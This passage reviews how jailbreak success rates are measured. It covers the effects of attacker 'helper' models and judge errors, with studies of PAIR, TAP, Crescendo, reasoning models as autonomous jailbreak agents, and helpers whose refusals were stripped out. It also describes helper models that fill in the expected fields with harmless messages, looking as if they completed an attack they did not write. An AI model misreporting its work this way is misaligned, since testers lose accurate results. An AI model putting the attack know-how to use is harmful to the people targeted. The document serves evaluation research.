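Feng and colleagues studied this variation between requests because they wanted to predict the result of a large attack from a small one. They made 100 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests and tried to forecast the success rate over 1,000. The obvious method, putting each request's observed success rate into the formula, was off by 12.0 percentage points on average and usually made the target look safer than it was. Part of the reason is that this method assigns a zero chance of success to any request with no successes in 100 attempts.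 A request with a true chance of 0.5% per attempt has a 61% probability of showing no success in 100 attempts, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000.

Their own method assumes that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that survive N attempts then follows approximately from the share that survived a smaller number n:

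share surviving N attempts ≈ share surviving n attempts × (n / N)^b

where b comes from fitting the curve to the data. With b = 0.4, for example, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 reduces the surviving share to about 40% of what it was. The average error of the forecasts fell to 1.7 points. But a beta distribution gives every request some chance above zero, so the formula always predicts that every request will break eventually. It cannot represent a complete gap in the helper's coverage. Feng and colleagues also caution that b describes one combination of attacker, target, judge and set of requests, and is not a universal constant.

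When Shade attacked Beam, few attempts succeeded for cyberattacks, influence operations and several other areas, but it still found a working attack in most scenarios. Reflection AI explains that Shade explores many unproductive paths by design, so the share of attempts that succeed doesn't show whether the model can be broken. A helper that explored less could raise that share without finding any new weakness.

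### What a comparison between targets assumes

To read a difference in success rates as a difference in robustness, one must assume that the helper does not refuse to write the prompts, that its prompts cover the targets' weak points, that it is equally suited to every target, and that the judge makes the same errors on every target.

How much a helper's refusals lower the measured success rate depends on whether they occur at random or always on the same requests. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success when the helper cooperates, the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts is 72%. A helper that refuses at random half the time lowers the chance per attempt to 2.5% and the chance over 25 attempts to 47%. A helper that always refuses the same half of the requests lowers the overall success rate to 36%, and extra attempts can never raise it above 50%. Testers can tell the two patterns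 apart by counting refusals for each request.

Gaps in coverage are harder to detect, because the record of a failed attack doesn't show which prompts the helper would never have written. The best check is to run a second attack that tends to produce different prompts. If the second attack has a similar budget and succeeds on requests where the helper always failed, the helper's coverage was incomplete. If it also fails, the gap may still exist, because both attacks may miss the same prompts.

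Using the same helper for every target doesn't make it equally suited to them all. For attacks without a history, one target is certain to look at least as safe as another with every possible helper only if it is at least as resistant to every prompt, meaning that its v(x, q) is no higher at any x. If some prompts work better on it than on the other target, a helper that mostly wrote those prompts could reverse the ranking.

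Experiments by Feng and colleagues suggest how much the choice of helper can matter. One attack, ADV-LLM, uses a helper trained on Llama 3 8B to write suffixes. Over 1,000 attempts, it succeeded on all requests with Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model it trained on, but on only 75% with GPT-4.1-mini. Jailbreak-R1, a helper trained to use a range of strategies, succeeded on 98.7% with Llama 3.1 8B and almost 100% with GPT-4.1-mini, a gap of about one point instead of 25. The close relation between ADV-LLM's helper and Llama 3.1 8B is a plausible explanation for the larger gap, but the experiment did not isolate its effect. The small gap with Jailbreak-R1 is less informative than it looks because both rates are close to the maximum.

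### Estimates, estimands and two conditions for comparing them

Chouldechova and colleagues borrow a distinction from statistics to explain when such comparisons are sound. An estimate is a number calculated from a sample, and an estimand is the exact quantity it is meant to approximate. In a medical trial, the share of patients alive after three years is an estimate, and the survival rate in the wider population is the estimand. It would be a mistake to judge a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate, however large the samples, because these are different estimands. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that red-teaming studies often make this kind of mistake.

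Their remedy is to define the estimand with a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

- a success criterion, meaning the verdict that a perfect judge would give on each answer
- a distribution of goals, meaning the population of harmful requests that matters
- the conditions, which cover the attacker's constraints, resources and information, and the attack method

They call the quantity being estimated the attack success probability. It is the probability that the attack succeeds by this criterion on a request drawn from that population under those conditions. The measured ASR estimates this probability using a real judge and a finite list of requests.

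They define an attack method as a process for turning requests into attack prompts. Its inputs include the system that constructs the attacks, which may be the target itself or a different model. A helper fits naturally into their framework as that system, so two tests with different helpers use different methods and have different estimands, even if everything else is the same.

Chouldechova and colleagues then give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence means that comparing the two estimands would support the claim being made. Measurement validity means that each measured rate is a sound estimate of its own estimand.

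They show how coherence can fail with a comparison that Huang and colleagues published in 2023. A new attack had a success rate of 89% on a version of Llama 2, compared with 31% for an older gradient attack. But the new attack used the best of 392 answers to each request, while the older one used a single answer. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, 392 answers would produce at least one success 98% of the time, so these figures cannot show that the new attack is better.

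A success rate can be invalid because of the requests as well as the judge. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on 160 supposedly harmful requests, and the judge counted 31% to 52% of them as successes in their original wording, depending on the target. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one, was borderline for seven, and was clearly allowed for two. A helper could score well on such requests without getting the target to do anything forbidden.

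Using the same procedure for every target doesn't guarantee a valid measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving an intelligence test in a language that some of the children don't speak. An identical procedure isn't always necessary, either. Measuring toxic speech in Canada requires different procedures for English and French, though the definition of toxic speech should be the same.

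The right choice of helper therefore depends on what the tester wants to compare. A tester should use the same helper on two targets to compare how well they resist one particular attacker. If the question is which target has the lower worst-case success rate, the tester should look for the strongest helper against each, and these may be different models. AdvPrompter is closer to this second approach because it trains a new helper for each target.

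### How judge errors change the rate

Even with a suitable helper, the judge can create a difference between targets. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real jailbreaks that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of other answers that it wrongly counts as jailbreaks. For one attempt per request, the measured rate is on average

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two targets both have a true success rate of 50%. The judge correctly classifies 80% of each target's answers but makes different kinds of error on each target. The error rates below follow from their figures.

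| | TPR | FPR | Calculation | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 76% | 16% | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 | 46% |
| Target B | 90% | 30% | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 | 60% |

Target B looks much weaker than target A, although the two are equally robust. Reporting only the judge's overall accuracy would hide the problem.

Real judges can be much less accurate than this. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four automatic judges on 596 answers that came with HarmBench, each labelled by three people. By majority vote, about 45% of the answers were harmful. The table gives each judge's precision, the share of its reported jailbreaks that were real, and its recall, or TPR. The last column follows from these figures.

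| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share it would report as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | about 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | about 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | about 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | about 3% |

The same answers could give a success rate of 3% or 53%, depending on the judge. Judge errors are probably smaller in careful studies than this range suggests. The three general-purpose models were small, Gao did not tune their instructions, and the answers came from the set that HarmBench's developers used to validate their own classifier. Gao also pooled the answers from many targets, so the study shows how large judge errors can be but not whether they differ between targets.

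*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) provides some evidence on that point for newer models. Its automatic judge, which combined three evaluators, wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers in a sample of 600 and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. The miss rate was 24.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% for Grok 4.3, so the assumption of equal errors was nearly true for these two targets. The miss rate differed more by subject, at 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. A helper that was especially good at biological requests would therefore get less credit than one that was equally good at cyberattacks.

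If testers know the error rates, they can reverse the formula:

α = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 on estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. The correction needs a sample of answers that people have labelled, and it works poorly with a weak judge. If TPR is 60% and FPR is 50%, the formula divides by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of ten points in α. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that using one set of error rates for several models requires the assumption of equal errors, which it calls the "judge-invariance assumption".

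Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision. This removes false successes but does not add back successes the judge missed. It can also mislead when a tester reuses the precision on a more robust target. The HarmBench classifier had a false positive rate of about 16% in Gao's data. On a target with a true success rate of 5%, the same error rates would give a measured rate of 20%, and multiplying by the original precision would lower this only to 17%.

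Published error margins can be too small for a similar reason. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which describes a multi-turn attack, estimates that its judge wrongly flags 12% of harmless answers and misses 15% of real jailbreaks. It gives an expected margin of about 2.5 points for the success rate. By the formula above, the error stays within that margin only when the true rate is between about 35% and 54%. If the target were never jailbroken, the measured success rate would still be 12%.

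False successes also accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose a target never complies, and the judge wrongly marks each of its answers as a success with an independent probability of 2%. If a request counts as a success when any of 25 attempts is marked as one, the measured success rate is 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%. The true rate is zero, so the measured rate is no longer a lower bound on it.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found signs of this in practice. They collected more than 6,000 human labels for answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. In one comparison, an attack that sends up to 10,000 random variations of each request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after they corrected for the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several apparent successes for each request, whereas PAIR and TAP stop at the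 first.

Schwinn and colleagues also found that judges were on average only slightly better than chance, and that their accuracy varied with the target and the attack. Their test was harder than ordinary use, because the researchers only labelled answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. Llama Guard had a false-positive rate of 7% in validation. At that rate, 90 attempts at a request would almost always produce at least one false success, yet PAIR recorded none on Claude 2. A judge's false-positive rate therefore varies with the answers it is given, and it may be highest for the evasive or half-compliant answers that a skilled helper tends to draw out.

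### A rate for one named attacker

A tester may reply that the worst case is the wrong thing to measure. No real attacker tries every possible prompt, and a developer may reasonably want to know how a model performs against someone with a free open model and a public red-teaming toolkit. That attacker's success rate is a legitimate estimand. In the framework of Chouldechova and colleagues, the tester only has to include the helper, the procedure and the budget in the conditions. The helper's refusals and gaps in coverage then stop being errors, because the real attacker would face them too.

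Chouldechova and colleagues accept a similar argument about comparing different kinds of harm. If a model complies more often with requests for adult content than with requests about crime, the test requests about crime may simply have been harder. The comparison is sound if both sets of requests reflect what users really send, but it then describes the model's behaviour in typical use, not its absolute vulnerability. Kaur also argues that safety evaluations support specific claims, which testers should state, and rejects the view that such evaluations are close to worthless.

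This defence is weak on realism because an attacker whose helper refuses can switch to another one. A rate that includes many refusals therefore describes only attackers who give up when a helper refuses. The rate also dates quickly as helpers improve. PAIR's best-known results used Mixtral, which was among the best open models at the time, but someone attacking the same targets today would have much stronger options. A rate of 10% with a named helper, procedure and budget can still accurately describe that attack years later, even if a new helper breaks the same target on most requests.

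## Experiments that cross many helpers with many targets

Researchers can start to separate the helper's skill from the target's weakness by running many helpers against each of many targets, which statisticians call a crossed design. In a grid of the results with a row for each helper and a column for each target, only the helper changes within a column and only the target changes within a row.

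Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of helper and target models. They conclude that an attack's success depends mainly on the capability gap between the two models. If they are right, the measured success rate of attacks on a target will rise whenever testers switch to a more capable helper, even though the target hasn't changed.

### The grid of 22 helpers and 29 targets

The helpers were 22 open models, with half a billion to 72 billion parameters, from five families: Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The researchers removed the helpers' refusals beforehand. The targets were the same 22 models in their original form, plus seven closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every target received the same standing safety instruction, and with it the targets rarely complied with harmful requests in their original wording.

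Panfilov and colleagues ran four attacks, PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo, on the first 50 requests in HarmBench. Each attack could use 24 or 25 prompts per request, far fewer than in the original PAIR and PAP experiments. The helper also acted as the judge during the attack, and the HarmBench classifier checked every answer afterwards. For each pair of helper and target, the researchers kept the result of the most successful attack.

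With only 50 requests, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Each cell of the grid is therefore a rough estimate, and trends across many cells are more reliable.

### Better models make better helpers

A helper's average success rate across the targets rose almost in a straight line with its MMLU-Pro score. Panfilov and colleagues report a Spearman correlation above 0.88 in their introduction and above 0.84 in their results. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, so either figure means that the ranking of the helpers by general ability was close to their ranking by success.

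The correlation was weaker for PAIR alone, at 0.67 on HarmBench and 0.62 on ClearHarm, a set of requests chosen to be unambiguously harmful. Part of the difference may come from combinations that were not tested. To save money and computing time, the researchers did not run Crescendo with the least capable helpers, and they ran TAP against closed targets only with the most capable ones. Each helper-target pair's result is the best of the attacks tried, so the capable helpers had more chances to get a high result. PAIR alone gives a fairer comparison, and the trend is still present there.

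The number of pairs also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. There were more than 600 pairs but only 22 helpers, many of them closely related, so the correlation between ability and success is based on only 22 data points. Within a family, the more capable models are mostly larger, and across families they are mostly newer and were trained differently. Any of these differences could contribute to the trend.

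Some of the advantage of capable helpers may come from following formatting instructions rather than from writing better jailbreaks. All four attacks require the helper to write its prompt in a set format, and Panfilov and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure if the helper got the format wrong. Counting these failures is reasonable because real testers would face them too, but a weak helper might have done better with a less strict format.

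Removing the refusals may also have damaged some helpers. MMLU-Pro scores changed by at most four points, but some helpers did much worse on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions. The largest drop was 18 points, for Qwen2.5-72B, the most capable helper, while Llama 3.3 70B lost almost nothing. The smallest models were the hardest to alter and often wrote incoherent or repetitive text afterwards. Damage to the small models would exaggerate the trend by making weak helpers look even weaker, while the losses among the large Qwen models would have the opposite effect. The researchers could not easily have avoided the problem, because unaltered helpers would have refused at different rates.

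### Persuasion and the social sciences

To see which kinds of knowledge go with success as a helper, Panfilov and colleagues also compared each helper's average success rate with its scores on several benchmarks and on the individual subjects within MMLU-Pro. Nearly all the correlations were high, since a model that does well in one subject usually does well in others. They were highest for subjects that the researchers group as social sciences, including psychology, health and philosophy, and generally lower for science, engineering and mathematics.

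The researchers suggest that good helpers rely on psychological insight and persuasion, as human con artists do. This is plausible for the four attacks they tested, which mostly use role-play, argument and gradual escalation, but it may not hold for more technical attacks.

It is also hard to establish a difference between subjects with only 22 helpers, and the science scores may have been less reliable. Qwen2.5-32B's chemistry score oddly rose by 18 points after the researchers removed its refusals, while no helper's psychology score changed by more than seven. If the science scores contain more random error, they would correlate less with success even if scientific knowledge mattered just as much.

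### A curve based on the capability gap

To turn the trend into a prediction, Panfilov and colleagues use the logit, which converts a proportion p into

logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The logit is 0 when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below. It grows without limit as p approaches 100%, so a straight line in logits becomes an S-shaped curve that always stays between 0% and 100%. The model has two parts:

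gap = logit(helper's MMLU-Pro score) − logit(target's MMLU-Pro score)

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

Here k sets how quickly success rises as the helper becomes more capable, and b sets the success rate when helper and target are equally capable. The researchers fitted k and b separately for each target. They also added one artificial point to each curve, representing an attacker that sends the request unchanged, and assigned it the MMLU-Pro score of random guessing, about 0.11. This attacker had one attempt instead of 24 or 25, which probably makes the curves a little too steep.

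Panfilov and colleagues give k = 1.5 and b = −0.7 for a typical target, excluding four early Llama models as outliers. The meaning of the minus sign is unclear because they write the formula in two ways. One version subtracts b, so a negative value raises the success rate, but the version in their appendix adds it. The typical curve probably uses the version that subtracts, because 19 of the 27 fitted targets have a positive b in the form used above, which adds it. In that form, the typical value is +0.7.

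Suppose a target scores 0.80 on MMLU-Pro and the helper scores 0.62, as the best helper in the study did. Their logits are 1.39 and 0.49, so the gap is −0.90. The logit of the success rate is then 1.5 × (−0.90) + 0.7 = −0.65, so the success rate is 34%. The same calculation gives the following rates for other helpers.

| Helper's MMLU-Pro score | Model with this score in the study | Predicted ASR on a target scoring 0.80 |
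|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Vicuna-13B | 5% |
| 0.40 | Mixtral | 12% |
| 0.62 | Qwen2.5-72B | 34% |
| 0.80 | none | 67% |

If b in the formula above were really −0.7, the last two rates would be 11% and 33%. With either value of b, a helper as capable as the target succeeds two or three times as often as the best helper in the study. The original TAP and PAIR experiments used Vicuna and Mixtral as helpers. A tester who still used one of them on a modern target could report a much lower success rate than a tester with a stronger open model.

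Panfilov and colleagues tested the method on new targets by combining the curves from one family of models and using them to predict results for models outside it. The combined Qwen2.5 curve predicted best and closely matched the success rates on the Gemini and OpenAI reasoning models. Results on ClearHarm, a different set of requests, also followed S-shaped curves, but the curves were steeper and every helper succeeded more often than on HarmBench.

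### Extending the curve to newer models

The newest targets in the study date from spring 2025, so applying the curve to current models means extrapolating. The researchers also extrapolated from it to predict how well human red-teamers will do. They treated a person as a helper with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898 and concluded that human attacks will become less effective as models pass that level. On the typical curve, such a person would succeed on 67% of requests against an equally capable target but only about 5% against one that scored 0.99.

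This forecast depends heavily on how one defines the gap, because two definitions that fit the existing data about equally well give very different forecasts. Panfilov and colleagues compared four definitions. On average across the targets, the difference in logits accounted for 64% of the variation in success, measured in logits, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two scores accounted for 66%. They preferred the difference in logits because they expect it to work better near the top of the scale, where they had few models to test. With the ratio, even a perfect target would be only ln(1 ÷ 0.898) = 0.11 ahead of the human, less than half the distance between a target scoring 0.80 and a helper scoring 0.62.

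MMLU-Pro is also least informative at the top of the scale. Once most strong models answer nearly every question correctly, the remaining differences may reflect faulty questions or how the test was run. The logit magnifies these differences, so a two-point lead between 0.90 and 0.92 counts about three times as much as one between 0.40 and 0.42. A tester who wants to apply the curve to the newest models would need to refit it using a harder benchmark.

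Two papers also provide direct evidence against treating people as helpers of fixed ability. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that human attackers carry a trick from one request to the next, while their own attacks do not. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, human red-teamers succeeded in every case evaluated.

### Targets that differ by more than their capability

Panfilov and colleagues report that more capable models are also harder targets. The highest success rate that any helper achieved against each target declined gradually as the target's score approached 0.62, the score of the best helper, and then fell quickly. After the researchers left out the four early Llama models, an S-shaped curve accounted for 83% of the variation.

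The evidence for the steep part of this curve comes almost entirely from closed models, because no open target scored above 0.63. The closed models differ from the open ones in more than general ability. They come from different companies, several reason at length before they answer, and their developers may have given them stronger safety training. Their MMLU-Pro scores came from published results, while the researchers tested the open models themselves without letting them write out their reasoning. Many of the questions take several steps to solve, so this difference in testing may make the closed models' advantage look larger than it is.

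Among the open targets, more capable models were not reliably more resistant. Llama 3.1 70B is much more capable than Llama 3.1 8B, but the best helper's success rate, estimated from curves fitted to each target, was about 85% on the larger model and 69% on the smaller.

The fits for five targets show how much the models differed. The fourth column gives the success rate, calculated from b, of a helper as capable as the target. R² is the share of the variation between helpers that the curve accounts for.

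| Target | k | b | ASR at equal capability | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.18 | −4.15 | 2% | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.65 | 1.52 | 82% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.05 | 2.83 | 94% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.18 | 0.30 | 57% | 0.31 |
| o3 | 1.01 | 0.73 | 67% | 0.29 |

The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 are extrapolations, because no helper was as capable as either. The curve also accounts for less than a third of the variation on these two targets, which were among the most capable in the study. A developer correcting a measured success rate for the helper's ability would probably be testing a similarly capable model, so the correction would be unreliable.

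The four early Llama models that Panfilov and colleagues treated as outliers, the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, were much more robust than their capability would suggest. The best helper had a capability score of 0.62, compared with 0.21 for Llama 2 7B, but the fitted curve puts its success rate against that model at only about 12%. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this robustness to heavy safety training, which later Llama models seem to have had less of, and conclude that such training can protect a model even from much stronger attackers.

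The capability gap therefore explains differences between helpers better than differences between targets. Going from the weakest helper to the strongest changes the logit of the success rate by about 3.3 on the typical curve, while b differs by about 7.1 between the most and least robust targets. In this study, a strong helper could still distinguish a robust target from a vulnerable one, but a weak helper would do this less well because its success rate would be low against both.

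### Changing the judge inside the attack

Because each helper also judged its own attacks, a capable helper might have succeeded partly by giving itself better feedback. Panfilov and colleagues tested this with PAIR by changing only the model that scored answers during the attack, keeping the helper fixed as Vicuna-7B in one set of runs and Llama 3 8B in another. More capable judges agreed more closely with the HarmBench classifier, but ASR@25 stayed almost the same across judges.

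ASR@1 did rise with the judge's ability. In this experiment, ASR@1 is the success rate when researchers count only the prompt that the judge picks as the most promising of the 25. A better judge was more likely to pick a prompt that had worked, but it did not lead the helper to write better prompts, even though the helper saw its scores. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that testers don't need an expensive judge during the attack if they check all the prompts afterwards.

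This makes it more likely that the main trend comes from the helpers' prompts than from their judging. But the experiment covered only PAIR and two fairly weak helpers, which may have been poor at learning from any feedback. The judge could matter more in TAP, where its scores determine which prompts the program develops further, or in Crescendo, where it determines when the program goes back a step.

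### Why Crescendo did worse than before

When Russinovich and colleagues introduced Crescendo, it beat PAIR in every comparison they made. Panfilov and colleagues used nearly equal budgets and found that PAIR did better overall, although Crescendo was ahead on some of the more robust targets. TAP was the best of the four attacks, and PAP was the weakest overall but did relatively well against better-protected models.

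Panfilov and colleagues attribute Crescendo's original success to its helper, GPT-4, which was far more capable than most open models of the time. This is consistent with how much Crescendo requires of its helper. If the explanation is right, the ranking of attack procedures depends on the helper, and a procedure that performs poorly with a small model may perform best with a strong one.

Panfilov and colleagues did not test the explanation by running Crescendo with GPT-4. Their study also used a smaller budget, with three runs of eight rounds for each task, while Russinovich and colleagues allowed ten independent runs of up to ten rounds. The smaller budget may have hurt Crescendo more than PAIR. Panfilov and colleagues also cite a comparison by Havaei and colleagues in which TAP did much better than Crescendo, which supports the new ranking but gives little evidence about its cause.

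### Helpers trained to attack

MMLU-Pro cannot measure skill that a helper gains from training on jailbreaks. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated with newer work, describes "investigator agents" that Li and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning to find prompts that produce a chosen behaviour. Some had only about a billion parameters but could jailbreak much larger models. Based on the capability gap, one would expect such small helpers to fail nearly always.

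AdvPrompter, described earlier, is another example. Its helper started as a version of Llama 2, so it was probably no more capable than its Llama 2 target. The curve for Llama 2 7B predicts a success rate of about 2% for an equally capable helper, but the trained helper reached 46.1% in ten attempts. The comparison is rough, because the AdvPrompter study used different requests and a more lenient judge. Still, much of the helper's success came from extra training on another model, and that training is unlikely to have raised its general ability.

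Panfilov and colleagues accept that their framework may miss such a jump, but reply that helpers trained against one target often work poorly on newer ones. So a benchmark score gives testers some guide to an ordinary helper's strength, but may give none for a specially trained helper.

### Reasoning models as helpers

The helpers in that grid were all ordinary chat models. Newer reasoning models write out a plan, hidden from the target, before they answer. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used four of these models as helpers against nine targets in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*. They wrote 70 new harmful requests, and each helper held a ten-turn conversation with each target about each request. This produced 4 × 9 × 70 × 10 = 25,200 answers. Three language models scored every answer from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could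 follow.

The study is best known for its overall success rate of 97.14%. This is the share of requests, 68 of 70, that drew a score of 5 at least once from any of the nine targets in conversation with any of the four helpers. But each request had 36 conversations, or 360 answers, in which to succeed. Scores of 5 were much rarer among individual answers, ranging by subject from 2.31% for drugs to 7.89% for cybercrime.

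Each helper's results also combine all nine targets, so the second column shows the share of requests for which the helper jailbroke at least one target.

| Helper | Requests broken on at least one target | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.85 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | 2.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 1.70 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 0.55 |

All four helpers had the same targets, requests and instructions, so a laboratory that used only Qwen3 235B would have judged the nine targets far safer than one that used DeepSeek-R1 or Grok 3 Mini. Which of those two ranks first depends on the measure. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on slightly more requests, but it often stopped once the target had complied, sometimes because its own safety training made it withdraw. Grok 3 Mini had the higher average because it kept asking for more detail.

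According to Hagendorff and colleagues, Qwen3 235B failed because it often told the target what it planned to ask, although its instructions forbade this, and at other times confused its role and tried to prevent a jailbreak. A benchmark of general knowledge such as MMLU-Pro might not predict such failures to carry out the task. Panfilov and colleagues found a strong trend across 22 helpers, but a single helper can depart far from it.

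As a control, Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, a model that does not write out its reasoning first. On ten of the requests, only four of its 900 conversation turns scored 5. They conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for high success rates. One control model is weak evidence for that, particularly since DeepSeek-V3's average harm score of 0.885 was higher than the score for Qwen3 235B, which does reason. The ordinary chat models in Panfilov and colleagues' grid also succeeded often when their attempts followed the PAIR or TAP procedure. Reasoning may help most when the procedure gives the helper little other support.

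Even the reasoning models did not appear able to jailbreak the target when given only a brief order to do so. The instructions that worked suggested persuasive strategies and explained how to respond to a refusal, and the helpers mostly used those strategies and added few of their own. The success rates therefore depend on the researchers' instructions as well as on the models' ability to plan.

The targets differed as widely as the helpers. Together, the four helpers drew a score of 5 from Claude 4 Sonnet on 3% of the requests, compared with 61% for GPT-4o and 90% for DeepSeek-V3. The figure was about the same for Llama 3.1 70B (33%) and the newer reasoning model o4-mini (34%), although o4-mini's general ability would suggest that it should be clearly harder to break. As with the early Llama models, the target's safety training seems to matter as much as its benchmark ranking.

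### Measuring the gap by model size

A third crossed study, *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* (2025), measured the gap between helper and target by model size. It found a correlation of 0.51 between the average harm in each pair's conversations and the logarithm of the ratio of the helper's size to the target's. Harm tended to be greater when the helper was larger relative to the target, but the size ratio accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between pairs. Size is a cruder measure of capability than MMLU-Pro, because a small new model can be more capable than a large old one.

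All three studies show that the choice of helper can greatly change the measured result. In two of them, success rose with the helper's ability or size relative to the target's. Hagendorff and colleagues did not measure this relation, and their four helpers would have been too few to establish it.

The studies also dealt with unwilling helpers in different ways. Panfilov and colleagues removed refusals before the experiment, and Hagendorff and colleagues left them in. *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* dropped the interactions in which the helper refused, leaving 4,684 of 6,000. Dropping refusals afterwards can bias the comparison. If a cautious helper refuses the most dangerous requests and a less cautious one attempts them all, the two are compared on different requests, and the cautious helper may look better or worse than it is. The same paper found a correlation of −0.93 between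 the frequency of refusals and average harm, much stronger than the correlation for size.

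## Experiments that change the helper and keep the target

If the target, requests, judge and budget stay the same, a change in the success rate must come from the helper or from chance. In a grid that pairs every helper with every target, each column makes this comparison for one target. Studies that cover fewer models often record why a helper did badly. It may have refused to write the prompts, written poor ones, or been given instructions and settings that suited a different model.

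### Helpers that refuse

The multi-turn attack in *ATTCK-R* needs a helper that can plan a conversation of up to eight turns and keep notes on the target's answers. The researchers tried several models in this role on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. Most refused, even when the instructions described the task as red teaming. Only the open Qwen-3 models complied throughout, so all the results come from three Qwen-3 helpers, with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters.

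One of the rejected helpers, Llama 3.3 70B, is larger than any of these three. The researchers measured how often it wrote a usable attack against three of the targets. A request cannot succeed without a usable attack, so this rate is also the highest success rate the helper could have reached.

| Target | Requests for which Llama 3.3 70B wrote a usable attack | Success rate with the Qwen-3 helpers |
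|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16% | 84% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 21% | 86% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17% | 65% |

A laboratory that used Llama 3.3 70B as the helper and counted refusals as failed attacks would have reported a success rate of at most 21% on Phi-3.5-mini. The Qwen-3 helpers broke the same target on 86% of requests. The refusals would also have hidden the differences between targets, because all three would have scored between 0% and 21%.

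Llama 3.3 70B has the general ability to do the task. Panfilov and colleagues removed the model's refusals before using it as a helper, and it kept almost all of its ability to follow instructions.

The refusals took two forms. In the first, the model declined in plain text instead of filling in the fields the program expected, which stopped the attack with an error that a tester would notice. In the second, the model filled in every field but wrote no real attack, and the two models exchanged long, harmless messages. A tester who looked only at the final count would think the target had withstood a full conversation. The researchers made the second form less common by rewording the instructions, but not by enough to make such models usable.

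The attacks that Llama 3.3 70B did complete were mostly weak, which the researchers attribute to the model refusing to write the stronger ones. Excluding refused requests would therefore not measure the helper's skill, because its tendency to refuse also affects the prompts it does write.

The researchers call the choice of helper the most significant limit on how far their results generalise. The results show what a compliant helper of a given size can do, but may not hold for helpers that are more capable or had different safety training. The researchers propose varying the helper and measuring how often it completes an attack and how often it succeeds, but leave this to future work. They also chose not to remove other models' refusals, partly for lack of time and partly because they think such work belongs in controlled settings.

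### Compliant helpers instead of the most capable ones

Testers can only use helper models that agree to help, and these are often not the most capable ones. Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, observe that earlier studies used either open models that do not refuse or private models without safeguards. At the time, closed models were well ahead in capability. *ATTCK-R* has the same imbalance, since its largest helper has 32 billion parameters and its targets include GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model released in 2026. The attack succeeded on 61% of the JailbreakBench requests against GPT-5.5. If success rises with the helper's capability relative to the target's, as Panfilov and colleagues found, a stronger helper would probably have succeeded on more of them.

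Statisticians call this a selection effect. Testers choose helpers that are willing to cooperate, and this also affects how skilled the chosen helpers are. As a result, better safety training in a helper can make the target look more robust. Suppose a laboratory has five possible helpers whose prompts would jailbreak one target on 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of requests if they all cooperated. The two best refuse, so the laboratory uses the third best and reports 40%. A year later, a new version of that helper also refuses, and the laboratory switches to the fourth best. The reported rate falls to 30%, although the target has not changed.

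Selection can also distort comparisons between attack procedures, because each group of researchers picks its own helper. *Leveraging the Context through Multi-Round Interactions for Jailbreaking Attacks* (Cheng, Georgopoulos and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack that asks a series of harmless-looking questions before the real one. The helper, WizardLM-70B, wrote the questions after seeing three handwritten examples. The attack succeeded on 86% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 62% for PAIR. But the paper's PAIR figures for GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Claude 2 are identical to those that Chao and colleagues had published for PAIR with Vicuna-13B as the helper. If Cheng and colleagues reused those figures, their attack had a helper with 70 billion parameters and PAIR had one with 13 billion, so some of the 24-point difference could come from the helper instead of the new attack.

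A helper's willingness to write jailbreak prompts can change between versions of the same model. In a preliminary test, Kritz and colleagues ran five helpers against GPT-4o on the first 50 HarmBench requests. With the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the helper, the attack succeeded on almost all of them. The June 2024 version did far worse because it nearly always refused, often soon after agreeing to help. The two versions also differ somewhat in ability, but the refusals are enough to explain the result.

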